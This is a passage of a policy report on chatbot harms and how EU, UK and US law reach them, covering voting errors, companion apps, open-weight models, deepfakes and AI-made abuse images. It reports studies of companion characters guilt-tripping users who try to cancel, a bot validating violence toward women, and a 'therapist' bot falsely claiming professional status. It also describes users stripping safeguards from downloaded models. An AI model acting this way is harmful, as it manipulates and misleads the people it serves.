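A wrong answer about voting does a different kind of harm, because a voter who misses a deadline cannot fix the mistake later. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good found that 13.9 percent of chatbots' answers to questions about how to vote, sampled in October 2026, were outdated or wrong on a stated fact (*New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, 2026). It judged that 5.9 percent could mislead a voter, for example into going on the wrong day. The study covered seven AI services and 63 close races in the US midterms, and took its questions word for word from Google's most common autocomplete suggestions.

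About a third of Claude's answers on voting were wrong or out of date, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. Anthropic told NPR that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit said it got comparable results on the web version. Questions in Spanish got no usable answer 32 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent for the same questions in English.

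Other tests found error rates near this level and far below it. ISD, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, found in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) that 12 percent of answers to general questions in English were inaccurate or outdated and could mislead voters. Another 16 percent left out something useful, such as a deadline. The news site CyberScoop reported that in a study by the States United Democracy Center (2026), a US group that works on elections, two chatbots had reached an error rate of zero in Arizona, Pennsylvania and Michigan by 2026. But ChatGPT's lists of candidates in the primaries for governor were incomplete 88.9 percent of the time, and the chatbots linked to official state election websites in fewer than half of their answers.

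The error rates probably differ so much because the tests covered different questions, states and models. The differences also suggest that the problem is fixable, since a chatbot that sent every voter to the official website would prevent much of the harm even when its own answer was out of date. The AI Act's high-risk rules would not require anyone to make that change to a general chatbot, and the Act would not protect voters in the United States, where these tests took place.

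### The AI Act duties that still apply

Article 50's disclosure duty binds the providers of general chatbots, but it does not improve the advice. The Act's ban on exploiting vulnerable people is stronger. Article 5(1)(b) forbids AI that exploits a person's age, disability or social or economic situation if its "objective, or the effect" is to distort their behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. The ban does not depend on the intended purpose, so a general chatbot can break it even if its provider never meant it to be a therapist. The European Commission's example is a therapeutic chatbot that takes advantage of people with mental disabilities to sell them expensive medical products or push them towards harmful behaviour.

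But the ban covers only a small part of the problem. A chatbot that encourages a vulnerable teenager to harm himself might break it, but one that kindly gives a poor answer or fails to mention a crisis line does not, because it has not exploited anyone. Depression may also not always count as a disability, in which case the man would have to belong to another protected group for the ban to protect him.

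Providers of the most advanced general-purpose models have broader duties under the EU AI Act. They must assess and reduce systemic risks, which can include risks to public mental health, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's account of the code of practice that accompanies the Act. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, whatever purpose the provider declares. Predictable use of a chatbot as a therapist can therefore be relevant to the risk assessment of the model behind it, even though that use does not make the chatbot itself high-risk.

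The providers must also report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for these models. A serious incident includes serious harm to a person's mental or physical health that the model directly or indirectly caused, or is reasonably likely to have caused. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models since August 2026.

These duties cover mental health, but mainly across a population. A provider could meet them with a sound assessment and sensible safeguards, and its chatbot could still give one person dangerous advice. The incident duty comes closer to addressing individual cases, but only after the harm has happened. It works best when one company runs both the model and the chatbot, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. If a small app uses another company's model, the model's provider may never learn what happened to the app's users.

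In the United States, duties of this kind come largely from the states. JCOTS counted 16 states that had passed chatbot laws by the end of July 2026. Several states also subpoenaed OpenAI over user safety, according to the Associated Press article *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026).

### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online intermediaries, places its heaviest duties on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026 the Commission made ChatGPT the first AI chatbot in this group by designating it a "very large online search engine" (Schumacher, 2026, *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules*).

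OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with its new duties under the EU's Digital Services Act. According to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (2026), it must assess and reduce systemic risks, including those to minors, users' physical and mental well-being, and elections. These duties cover both the crisis conversations and the voting errors, whether or not OpenAI calls ChatGPT a therapist. The largest services can be fined up to 6 percent of their worldwide turnover.

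It is uncertain how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that the 159.1 million people in the EU who use its search function are only part of its audience. Much ChatGPT use involves no web search. The duties clearly apply if the depressed man asks for the nearest clinic and ChatGPT searches the web, but OpenAI could argue that they do not apply if he describes his evening and the model replies without searching.

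The DSA also requires OpenAI to assess "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function may be one. That seems the better reading, because the same model handles search and chat in the same window, and a risk assessment covering only search would make little sense. But the Commission has not settled the question, and it designated Snapchat's social network but not its messaging service.

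Designation will also let approved researchers request OpenAI's data to study systemic risks. They could check OpenAI's estimates of users in crisis, including the false-alarm rate, which outsiders cannot check now. Their access to data from ordinary chats may depend on the same unsettled question.

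## Companion apps designed for attachment

Most companion apps are too small for the Digital Services Act duties that now bind ChatGPT. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU. Character.AI, one of the largest companion apps, has about 20 million worldwide, according to the Paris law clinic DIGILAW Clinique at SciencesPo and the European consumer organisation BEUC. People sometimes grow attached to ChatGPT, but the makers of apps such as Replika and Nomi advertise a friend or partner, and their income depends on users wanting to keep that companion.

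### How attachment earns money

Companion apps with a memory store what users tell them and bring it up later, so the character seems to know the user. This gives users a reason to stay, because a rival app would know nothing about them. Companies also sell access to the memories. Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues found in *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) that when a Paradot user taps to see a character's memories, the app first shows a pitch to upgrade.

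Many companion apps also let users choose the character's personality or mood, and reply in the users' own emotional tone, which builds rapport and encourages them to confide. These confidences have commercial value. Snap's privacy policy, for example, lets it use what people tell My AI, the chatbot in Snapchat, for targeted advertising.

Characters simulate needs such as hunger, sadness or longing for the user. Replika has a diary of what the character supposedly did and thought while the user was away. Linky sends dozens of notifications a day, most of them suggestive. Return visits earn the apps money, most visibly in HiWaifu, which plays a full-screen video advertisement every time the user opens a chat.

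Replika, Linky and Paradot also turn the relationship into a game with levels. Replika awards points for every message, and more for longer ones. Higher levels unlock features such as greater "intimacy" with the character. Replika offers friendship for free but charges users who want the character to be a girlfriend, husband, sibling or mentor. Users buy clothes and personality traits with virtual coins and gems, which make it harder to see how much real money they spend.

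The last feature is that characters reproach users who try to leave. Rauh and colleagues told a character in each of five apps that they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app. Nomi's character answered, "Wait, please don't go! I value our friendship and would miss you deeply". Linky's and Replika's asked them to explain themselves, while HiWaifu's described itself walking away. These were single messages, but De Freitas and colleagues had audited goodbyes in six companion apps and found manipulation in five, including appeals to guilt and descriptions of physically holding the user back. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), these tactics significantly increased engagement in a sample of the general population.

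Attachment could also make people easier to sell to. *The Limits of Artificial Companionship* (Figueroa, 2026) argues that the law should ban undisclosed advertising in conversations with companion apps, because people do not expect a sales pitch from a chatbot they treat as a friend. Each misled purchase may be trivial, but the losses add up across millions of users. Some individual losses are already large, and the paper cites a woman who discovered that her husband had spent $10,000 on a virtual girlfriend.

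### An audit of five apps

Rauh and colleagues at the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin listed more than 130 companion apps and chose the five with the most users among those that simulate a relationship and let people customise the character. One researcher then followed a script in three rounds, first signing up, then trying everything available without paying, and finally buying, using and cancelling a subscription. Two researchers independently marked up the recordings of each app from the second and third rounds.

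They looked partly for dark patterns, which are designs that steer people's choices or information in ways that benefit the company and disadvantage the user. They counted 276 of these, along with 171 human-like design elements and 55 cases of stereotyping or erotic content. The table leaves out 89 dark patterns, such as pop-up advertisements and some reward schemes, that fitted neither of the two main types.

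| App | Missing, unclear or misleading information | Skewed or restricted choices | Human-like design | Stereotypes and erotica |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiWaifu | 14 | 21 | 19 | 3 |
| Linky | 14 | 20 | 18 | 33 |
| Nomi | 15 | 22 | 25 | 4 |
| Paradot | 18 | 13 | 58 | 13 |
| Replika | 26 | 24 | 51 | 2 |
| Total | 87 | 100 | 171 | 55 |

The apps most often skewed users' choices by making the company's preferred option more prominent, such as a large "subscribe" button beside a tiny X. More unusually, Linky suggested that the user switch off their VPN, which protects privacy, and Paradot charged more for white skin tones than for any others. Among the human-like elements, 61 implied that the character had inner states such as emotions, and 46 presented it as able to act in the physical world, such as by going out for coffee. Linky had most of the erotic content, including incest themes on its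 opening screen.

The counts measure how often researchers noticed a pattern, not how much harm it did. Some cases were matters of judgement, and annotators disagreed about 12 percent of the 89 dark patterns outside the main types. The researchers did not audit an ordinary mobile game or dating app for comparison, so the counts cannot show that companion apps use more dark patterns than other apps that sell extras. The audit covered only a new user's first days, in November 2025. Attachment takes longer to form, so the audit may have missed the pressure that long-term users face.

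### Three vulnerable profiles

SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique and BEUC tested apps with invented users, holding unscripted conversations of about half an hour over six weeks in December 2025 and January 2026. Mark, who wanted a girlfriend, talked to Replika. Maya, who needed advice on her mental health and an abusive relationship, talked to a "therapist" character on Character.AI. Anna, a minor, talked to My AI.

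Replika at first questioned Mark's more dangerous opinions. Once the conversation turned romantic, it flirted and proposed dates, although he had left it set to "friend". When he said he sometimes wanted to beat women, it validated his feelings. The app also pushed the paid version harder when conversations became emotionally or sexually intense. But it refused sexual talk about minors and referred him to helplines when he mentioned suicide.

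Character.AI's therapist chatbot alternated between claiming and denying that it was a professional. It told Maya that her secrets were safe, and it did not refer her to emergency services when she described violence, a child in danger and thoughts of suicide. After she stopped writing, the service emailed her to bring her back.

My AI refused to flirt with the test profile Anna and referred her to trusted adults and crisis services, though it sometimes cut off the conversation while she was distressed. Each profile used only one app, so the differences between apps may partly reflect the profiles. Still, the My AI test shows that a company can build a popular chatbot that resists romance with children.

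### What studies find about loneliness and dependence

*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) reports an experiment by De Freitas and colleagues in which talking to an AI companion eased loneliness about as much as talking to another person, partly because users felt heard. The relief may be brief. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) summarises research in which companions help with momentary loneliness, but heavy, dependent use can make loneliness worse, especially for people with little human support.

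The evidence on addiction is less alarming than the apps' design suggests. In a randomised trial, 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games for 21 days. Four weeks later, the word games had been more habit-forming. This counts against the idea that companions are addictive in themselves, but people whom researchers assign to a companion may differ from those who seek one out.

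The most useful study for judging long-term harm is *Living with AI Companions* (2026), in which Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again after about a year. Heavier users at the start tended to remain heavier users, and they came to use the chatbot more for companionship and to tell it more about themselves.

Early use had no significant direct link with later well-being, but it had a tiny indirect one. People who used the chatbot heavily at the start usually still did so a year later, and heavy users at that point had lower well-being, mainly because they spent less time with other people in person. By this route, someone who began as a heavier user than about five in six others would score only 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations lower on well-being a year later. The researchers measured later chatbot use and time with other people at the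 same time, so people with few friends may have turned to the chatbot rather than lost friends because of it.

An average this small can hide serious harm to a few people, and the study lost touch with almost two thirds of its participants, whose experience may have been different. But the study does not support the claim that companion apps make most of their users substantially worse off. This matters legally because the AI Act bans manipulation only where it causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm.

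### The manipulation ban, element by element

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act bans harmful manipulation of anyone, and Article 5(1)(b) bans exploiting certain vulnerable people. Paul, Weiss' *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* explains that under both bans, the system must aim to materially distort someone's behaviour, or have that effect, in a way that makes significant harm reasonably likely. Breaches carry the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover.

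Article 5(1)(a) requires a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique. SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique and BEUC read the European Commission's guidelines as applying "purposefully" to how the product is meant to work, not to the developer's state of mind, although the word seems to require proof of the company's intent. On that reading, a character's plea not to cancel qualifies if the company set up the character to keep customers. The plea is harder to classify if the model learned the behaviour in training, but the Commission expects providers to prevent manipulative behaviour they can reasonably foresee. Relationship levels are visible to users, so they are not subliminal, but they may still be manipulative.

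Article 5(1)(b) of the EU AI Act does not require a manipulative technique, but it covers only vulnerabilities that come from age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. According to Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, the Commission reads "vulnerabilities" broadly, to include emotional and cognitive ones. It still does not count loneliness as a listed situation. The ban can therefore protect a lonely 14-year-old because of her age, while a lonely man of 40 with no disability or financial trouble has to rely on Article 5(1)(a).

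**Distorted behaviour** requires the person to make a decision they would not otherwise have made. The finding that manipulative goodbyes prolong conversations is good evidence of this, and a user who gives up trying to cancel a subscription would be a clear case. Affection alone is not enough, since people can knowingly choose to spend their evenings with a chatbot.

The Commission reads "significant harm" to include psychological and financial harm as well as physical harm, so a regulator does not have to show a physical injury. It is harder to say how severe the harm must be. A chatbot that encourages self-harm would meet the test, and Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, gives such chatbots as an example in *Prohibited practices*. Losing $10,000 to a virtual girlfriend could also qualify. Gradually seeing less of one's friends probably would not, because the average effect on well-being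 appears to be small.

A regulator could argue that a companion app seriously harms a minority of heavy users, even if most are fine. The ban covers harm that is only "reasonably likely", so the regulator would not have to wait for a death. But it would need data on the heaviest users, which the companies hold. The Commission also says the bans should be interpreted narrowly, because breaking them interferes most with other people's freedoms and brings the highest fines. SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique and BEUC object that this tolerates manipulation up to a certain level. They are right about the effect, though a ban without a threshold could also catch much ordinary persuasion.

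### Unfair commercial practices

The EU's 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive applies alongside the AI Act and does not require significant harm. It bans misleading or aggressive practices likely to make consumers take a commercial decision they would not otherwise have taken. It covers many of the audited designs because the companies sell subscriptions and virtual goods.

Misleading claims are the easiest to judge. Rauh and colleagues found apps that advertised "infinite" memory, listed features as free when they had paid limits, and left out what a subscription included. Health claims are less clear-cut, because the directive forbids falsely claiming that a product can cure illness, but companies can make vaguer promises. Replika's developer markets it as able to improve users' emotional well-being, according to Reuters' *Italy's data watchdog fines AI company Replika's developer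 $5.6 million* (2025).

An aggressive practice involves harassment, coercion or undue influence. The reproachful goodbyes in the Dublin audit were responses to a threat to unsubscribe, and ending a paid contract is a commercial decision. One sad message might not amount to undue influence, but repeated pleas to a user the company knows is dependent would make a much stronger case.

The test under the directive is normally how a practice would affect the average consumer, who is reasonably well informed and would presumably not keep paying out of concern for a program's feelings. But if a practice targets a clearly identifiable group that is vulnerable because of mental infirmity, age or credulity, the test is its effect on an average member of that group. The Commission's 2021 guidance treats vulnerability as dependent on the situation. The directive may therefore give lonely adults protection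 that Article 5(1)(b) does not.

The directive protects economic choices, so it is harder to apply when a user never pays and loses only time and human company. The proposed Digital Fairness Act could cover more design aimed at creating attachment.

### Data protection and the Replika fine

Conversations with a companion often reveal details of someone's health or sex life, which the GDPR protects more strictly than other personal data. A company needs a legal basis for using any personal data and must tell people what it will do with it. Replika's policy treats sharing sensitive information as consent to its use. Character.AI asks users to leave such information out of their chats, even though they can confide in a "therapist" character there. Linky and Nomi said they could use data for "any purpose", although the GDPR requires companies to specify their purposes.

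Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, has gone furthest against these practices. In February 2023 it ordered Replika to suspend its service in Italy, citing risks to children. In April 2025 it fined Replika's maker, the US company Luka, €5 million. According to the European Data Protection Board's *AI*, the Garante found that until the suspension Luka had not identified a legal basis for using people's data, had an inadequate privacy policy, and had no age checks, although it said minors could not use the service. The Garante also found flaws in the age check Luka later added. It left open a separate inquiry into the data behind Replika's AI model.

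The €5 million fine, then about $5.6 million, was substantial for this market. Rauh and colleagues cite a TechCrunch report that all companion apps together were on track to earn $120 million in 2025. The fine may also have helped to change Luka's conduct. When the Paris testers tried to sign up as minors, Character.AI and My AI turned them away but then accepted the same email address with a higher age, while Luka's Replika blocked the address.

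The case did not deal with how the app builds attachment. A company can have a lawful privacy notice and a working age check and still charge for each level of affection. In the Dublin audit, seven months after the decision, Replika had more dark patterns in the two main categories than any of the other four apps.

### Rules that nobody enforces

The GDPR requires companies outside the EU that serve people there to appoint a representative inside it, so that authorities and users have someone to contact. The five companies in the Dublin audit are based in the United States, Singapore and Hong Kong. Only the company behind Replika had appointed a representative, according to AI Accountability Lab's *AI Companions* (2026). The terms of Replika, Paradot, Nomi and Linky apply the law of California, Maryland or Singapore. Rauh and colleagues consider such clauses incompatible with EU consumer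 rights.

By July 2026, the lab knew of only two GDPR fines against companion apps, both Italian. The second was €158,000, against Character.AI's maker, partly for shortcomings in its privacy notice and protection of minors, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI*. That is less than one cent per monthly user. The lab knew of no investigation of companion apps under consumer law.

National authorities are mostly responsible for enforcing Article 5, and anyone may complain to them. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes this system as highly fragmented. An authority in a small country would have to pursue a foreign company with no local office and prove psychological harm, probably without access to the company's data.

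A company has a duty in every case below. The table shows whether the problem is that the duty is too narrow or that enforcement is too weak.

| Harm | Closest rule | Why it continues |
|---|---|---|
| An adult gradually replaces friends with a companion | Article 5(1)(a) | Narrow duty: the harm is rarely "significant" |
| An app exploits an adult's loneliness | Article 5(1)(b) | Narrow duty: loneliness is not a listed vulnerability |
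| An app misleads users about paid features | Unfair commercial practices law | Weak enforcement: no known investigation |
| A character pressures a user not to cancel | Unfair commercial practices law | Weak enforcement, and no ruling yet on what counts as undue influence |
| A company uses intimate chats without a clear legal basis | GDPR | Weak enforcement: two known fines, both in Italy |
| A child gets past the age check | GDPR | Weak enforcement, and checks that are easy to evade |

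Authorities could start on the consumer and data protection cases without new legislation or proof of psychological harm. Much of the evidence is in the apps' subscription screens and published terms, which an investigator can record in an afternoon.

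## Open models run on a private computer

An investigator can sign up for a companion app and record what it does, but when an open-weight model runs on someone's home computer, there is no service to sign up for and usually no company that knows the model is running. The personal-use exclusion frees the user from deployer duties in both cases, but with a local model nobody else can step in after the download. This matters greatly for child sexual abuse images. It seems to matter much less for the fake nudes that spread around schools, because teenagers can make those with simple online tools.

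### After the download

A person can run a model at home by downloading its weights from a model host and opening them with free software. The model then works without an internet connection. There is no account to close, no company log to scan or hand to the police, and no filter unless the user installs one.

The publisher can also no longer fix the model for everyone at once, the way OpenAI fixed GPT-5's answers about psychosis. The publisher can only release a better version and hope that people switch to it.

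Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, a company that releases a model's weights permanently loses the ability to monitor its use, ban users and withdraw it. Users can also remove the safeguards built into the model. In AISI's tests of two leading open models, safeguards hardly interfered with the work, although one model occasionally refused a task.

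Even an unaltered model is probably less safe than a hosted product built on it. Running one is similar to using the bare connections that Cantor and colleagues tested, which did worse than the companies' websites.

### What a home computer can run

The best open-weight models are only a few months behind the best closed ones, whose weights the companies keep private. *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, reports that open models trailed by an average of four months between January and May 2026 on the group's index of ability, which combines many tests. In October, Epoch AI put the lag in cyberattack skills at six to seven months. AISI estimated the same lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

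These tests may overstate how good open models are. *How far behind are open models?*, a forum analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts the lag at four to six months on tests with public questions but eight to ten months on tests with secret ones. A developer can train a model on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the secret tests are probably more accurate.

An open model only a few months behind the best may be too large to run on a home computer. Kimi K3, a leading open model from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the investor Tunguz. Even if each parameter took up only half a byte, the file would be 1,400 gigabytes, about 44 times the memory of the best gaming graphics card.

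Home users run smaller models instead. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that one such card, at under $2,500, could run models as good as the best from 6 to 12 months earlier. It added that the real lag may be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models for particular tests. In a talk on the website of the conference organiser AI Engineer (2026), Ahmad Osman made what he called a conservative forecast that by late 2027 one card would match GLM-5.2, a leading open model from June 2026. AISI found GLM-5.2 about level with closed models from late 2025 and early 2026, so on that forecast the home lag would be nearly two years. A home user in late 2026 can therefore probably run something like the best hosted chatbots of 2025, which is good enough for a fluent companion or a convincing scam message.

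The lag hardly matters for pictures, because image models are much smaller and by 2024 people could already run and adapt good ones on consumer computers.

### Sexual images of real adults

The best count of tools for faking real people comes from the Oxford Internet Institute study *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025). The researchers searched two large model hosts, Civitai and Hugging Face, for image models whose names, tags or descriptions showed they were meant to depict an identifiable person. For ethical reasons, they did not generate any images. They found almost 35,000 such models by December 2024. Nearly all were on Civitai under the tag "Celebrity", and people had downloaded those 14.9 million times since November 2022.

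Most of the files were small add-ons that adapt a general image model to one person's appearance. Some creators needed only about 20 photographs, so the target does not have to be famous. One person whose likeness was offered as a "celebrity" had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

The finding that 96 percent of the models depict women comes from a sample of 2,083 models that the researchers labelled by hand. The full collection looks similar. Of the 100 most downloaded models, 97 depicted a woman, one a man and two mixed groups.

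The count measures the supply of tools and is a rough guide to the amount of abuse. One download can lead to thousands of images or none, and many of the models may never have produced anything sexual. Only 14.5 percent carried the tag "sexy", and 0.2 percent the tag "nude". But Civitai forbade sexual depictions of real people, which gave uploaders a reason to leave such tags off, and 14 of the 100 most popular models depicted performers in pornography. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, a separate analysis of more than 40 million images and 230,000 models on Civitai, also reports a disproportionate rise in sexual content and many models that mimic real people. Both studies describe the site before Civitai updated its policy.

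Local use matters for this harm because closed services filter their output. Hawkins and colleagues note that fakes of real people are often harder to make with these services.

Teenagers who fake nudes of classmates seem to rely less on local models than on "nudify" apps, which turn an ordinary photo into a nude and usually run on a company's servers. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026) describes a case in Spain in which 20 girls aged 11 to 17 came forward as victims of such apps. Eleven boys had made or passed on the images. The report also cites a study by UNICEF, ECPAT and INTERPOL in 11 countries, in which at least 1.2 million children said their pictures had been turned into sexual deepfakes within a year.

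In Britain, children made 420 reports of suspected faked sexual images of themselves in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. Some of those images may have been made with ordinary editing software.

None of these figures separates apps from models on private computers, but a 14-year-old has little reason to set up a model when an app does the same thing in seconds. Authorities can also pursue the company behind an app, and the EU has now banned AI systems of this kind.

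### Child sexual abuse images

The Internet Watch Foundation is a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and gets it removed. In 2025 its analysts confirmed 8,029 realistic AI-made items, including 3,443 videos, up from 13 videos the year before. Of the AI videos, 65 percent fell into the most severe legal category, compared with 43 percent of the non-AI criminal videos.

AI images made up only about 1 percent of the child sexual abuse images the Internet Watch Foundation dealt with in 2025, according to its *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*. But Pandey (2026) reports in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* that the charity found 6,310 AI images in the first half of 2026, 40 percent more than in all of 2025.

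These counts cover only what analysts came across, and they err in both directions. Analysts record an item as AI-made only if its source or hidden file data shows it, so they may class a realistic fake as a photograph. They cannot see material that people keep on their own devices or send through encrypted channels. But one person can post many images of the same invented child, so the totals do not show how many offenders there are.

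Offenders clearly prefer local models for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. On the dark web forums that the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) monitors, they warn each other against hosted services for fear that a company could identify them, and some forums ban members who use these services. Several open video models came out in 2025 and immediately became popular with offenders, according to the IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*. That probably explains much of the jump from 13 videos to 3,443.

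In December 2025 analysts found 202 specialised models on a single forum, some of which reproduced the likenesses of children the police had already identified as victims. One survivor, whom the IWF calls Olivia, is now in her twenties. Her abuser's pictures have circulated for years, and offenders have used them to make models that anyone can download for free. Synthetic images of her are therefore not victimless. Investigators also lose time working out whether a child in a picture is real and in danger.

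Hosted services are part of this problem too. In 2025 the IWF found companion websites that offered sexual conversations with simulated child characters and generated criminal images alongside them. People had reached these sites through advertisements on mainstream social media. Unlike the forums, these sites have operators who decide what their product does.

### Cloned voices, private companions and unrestricted chatbots

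Cloning a voice on a home computer gives a fraudster some protection, because a hosted voice service may hold an account, a payment record and a copy of the cloned recording. But the fraudster still has to call or message the victim and receive the money, which leaves traces with phone companies and banks. Investigators therefore lose one lead among several. Losing that lead matters most when the caller wants to frighten or humiliate someone and never asks for money. Fraud statistics are a poor guide to how often callers use local tools, since a victim rarely knows which tool produced the voice.

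A companion run on a home computer is in some ways better for its user than the apps that Rauh and colleagues audited, because no company is selling levels of intimacy, sending notifications or collecting confessions for advertising. But nothing outside the model detects a crisis, there is no age check, and the user can set up a character that agrees with everything. A person who wants a companion to approve of violence against women, as Replika partly did for the test profile Mark, can write one that does. Hosted services probably have far more users and so account for most of the harm, but a user at home may be much harder to help.

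People also share language models that have been altered to stop refusing requests. Much of what these models write is legal and easy to find elsewhere, such as crude jokes, erotic fiction or blunt medical information. They add to the danger only when they provide something users could not easily get otherwise, and the clearest evidence that they do concerns cyberattacks.

### Cyberattacks and biology

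AISI gave the models 70 short hacking tasks, from beginner to expert level, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai publishes, did about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier. AISI also ran the models in a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model almost seven months older. The simulated network had no defenders who could react, so a real company would be harder to attack.

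In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before the fixes reached users. It did this for six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release.

Both results come from tests, so they measure what the models can do, not harm they have caused. The models are also too large to run on one gaming graphics card. A criminal group can rent or buy the hardware, and a determined individual can rent it. A company that rents out computers knows who pays but does not normally read what a customer's model writes. The typical home user is a small part of this risk, though that could change within a couple of years if small models keep catching up with larger ones.

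Biology is harder to judge. AISI cautions that its cyber results do not carry over to other abilities. Before OpenAI released the open model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its staff trained a copy to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology, and reported that it stayed below the company's threshold for high risk. That result is out of date, because open models have improved a great deal since. On Epoch AI's index, gpt-oss-120b scores about 141 and Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, about 152, a larger gap than the roughly 8 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A biological weapon also takes materials and laboratory skill, which a downloaded model does not provide, so a high score on biology questions would not show how much the danger had grown.

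### What criminal law reaches, and how offenders are found

No provider can see what happens on a private computer, so the law mostly has to deal with the individual, after the fact and only if someone finds them. For example, Steven Anderegg, a Wisconsin man who made sexual images of children with an open image model, came to the authorities' attention when he sent an image to a minor on Instagram, according to the consumer technology site Techlicious. Meta flagged the message to the US clearing house for such reports, which it could not have done if he had sent nothing. Investigators then obtained a search warrant and found hundreds more images on his devices.

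Prosecutors charged him with producing, distributing and possessing the images and with sending one to a minor. On 25 August 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the possession charge (ISBA, *U.S. v. Anderegg*, 2026). The US group PACT explains in *Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM is Constitutionally Protected* that, under earlier Supreme Court rulings, the US constitution protects the possession at home of AI images that show no particular child. The ruling did not affect the other three charges, and it does not protect images of an identifiable child, such as those a model of Olivia would produce.

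In Britain, by contrast, it was already a crime to make or possess child sexual abuse images, whether or not AI was involved. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 also makes it a crime to adapt, possess or supply an AI tool for creating them, with up to five years in prison, according to the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*. The official online text of *Crime and Policing Act 2026, Part 5* (2026) still marked the offence as "prospective", or not yet in force, in late August. The criminal defence firm Lawtons describes a similar offence of making or supplying tools that create fake nudes of any person, with up to three years in prison.

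Making it an offence to possess the tool helps the police once they have a suspect's computer, because they no longer need to find an illegal image on it, but it does little to help them find the computer. The Act's only new power to inspect devices applies at the border, where officers can require anyone they reasonably suspect of carrying abuse images to unlock a phone or laptop.

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) found in its 2026 report that the EU had no uniform ban on AI-made child sexual abuse images. EU institutions were negotiating a directive that would create one, but the Council, which represents national governments, wanted an exemption for personal use. That exemption would leave the same gap for private users in criminal law that the AI Act already leaves. The IWF was still pressing for action in October, in *IWF urges EU action as more AI child sexual abuse images found*.

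In February 2025 Europol supported authorities from 19 countries in an operation against a group that distributed fully AI-generated abuse material. They identified 273 suspects and made 25 arrests, but Europol said the lack of national laws on such material had made the investigation exceptionally hard.

In both the Anderegg and Europol cases, the offenders had sent material to someone else. Messages, forum posts, payments and border crossings give the police leads. A person who makes images, tells nobody and shares nothing will probably never be found, and the person in the images may never know. The state could change this only by searching private computers without suspicion, which would be a far greater intrusion than the one the AI Act's drafters avoided by exempting personal use. Britain's National Crime Agency has said that policing cannot solve the problem alone and that the harm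 has to be stopped at its source (Jacques, 2026, *IWF reports sharp rise in AI‑generated child sexual abuse material online*).

Criminal law also does not cover harms that involve no crime, such as a depressed man getting terrible advice from a chatbot he runs at home.

### What people gain from running models themselves

The features of local models that prevent monitoring are also their main attractions. A person can ask a local model about an illness, a debt or a violent partner without sharing the question with a company. A hospital or law firm can use one to work with confidential files on its own machines. The model also stays the same for as long as its owner wants, because no company can alter or retire it.

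Researchers also need open weights, because some safety research requires examining a model's parameters. AISI's own Model Transparency team relies on such access.

Open models also give buyers an alternative to a few large firms. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and office tasks for which companies pay Anthropic. Open models can be much cheaper. AISI paid about $15 per task with Claude Opus 4.6 and estimated that GLM-5.2 would cost $6, counting only tasks that both models always solved.

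The two sides disagree most about security. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Papadatos is probably right about hospitals, which often run old software they cannot quickly replace. Delangue's argument is stronger for software companies, which can use the same model to find and fix a flaw before anyone exploits it, provided users install the fix quickly.

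The benefits of open models come almost entirely from general models. Most of the tools that Hawkins and colleagues counted are add-on files for depicting a specific person, usually a woman who did not consent. A model host can delete those files and still offer the general models.

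## The EU ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people

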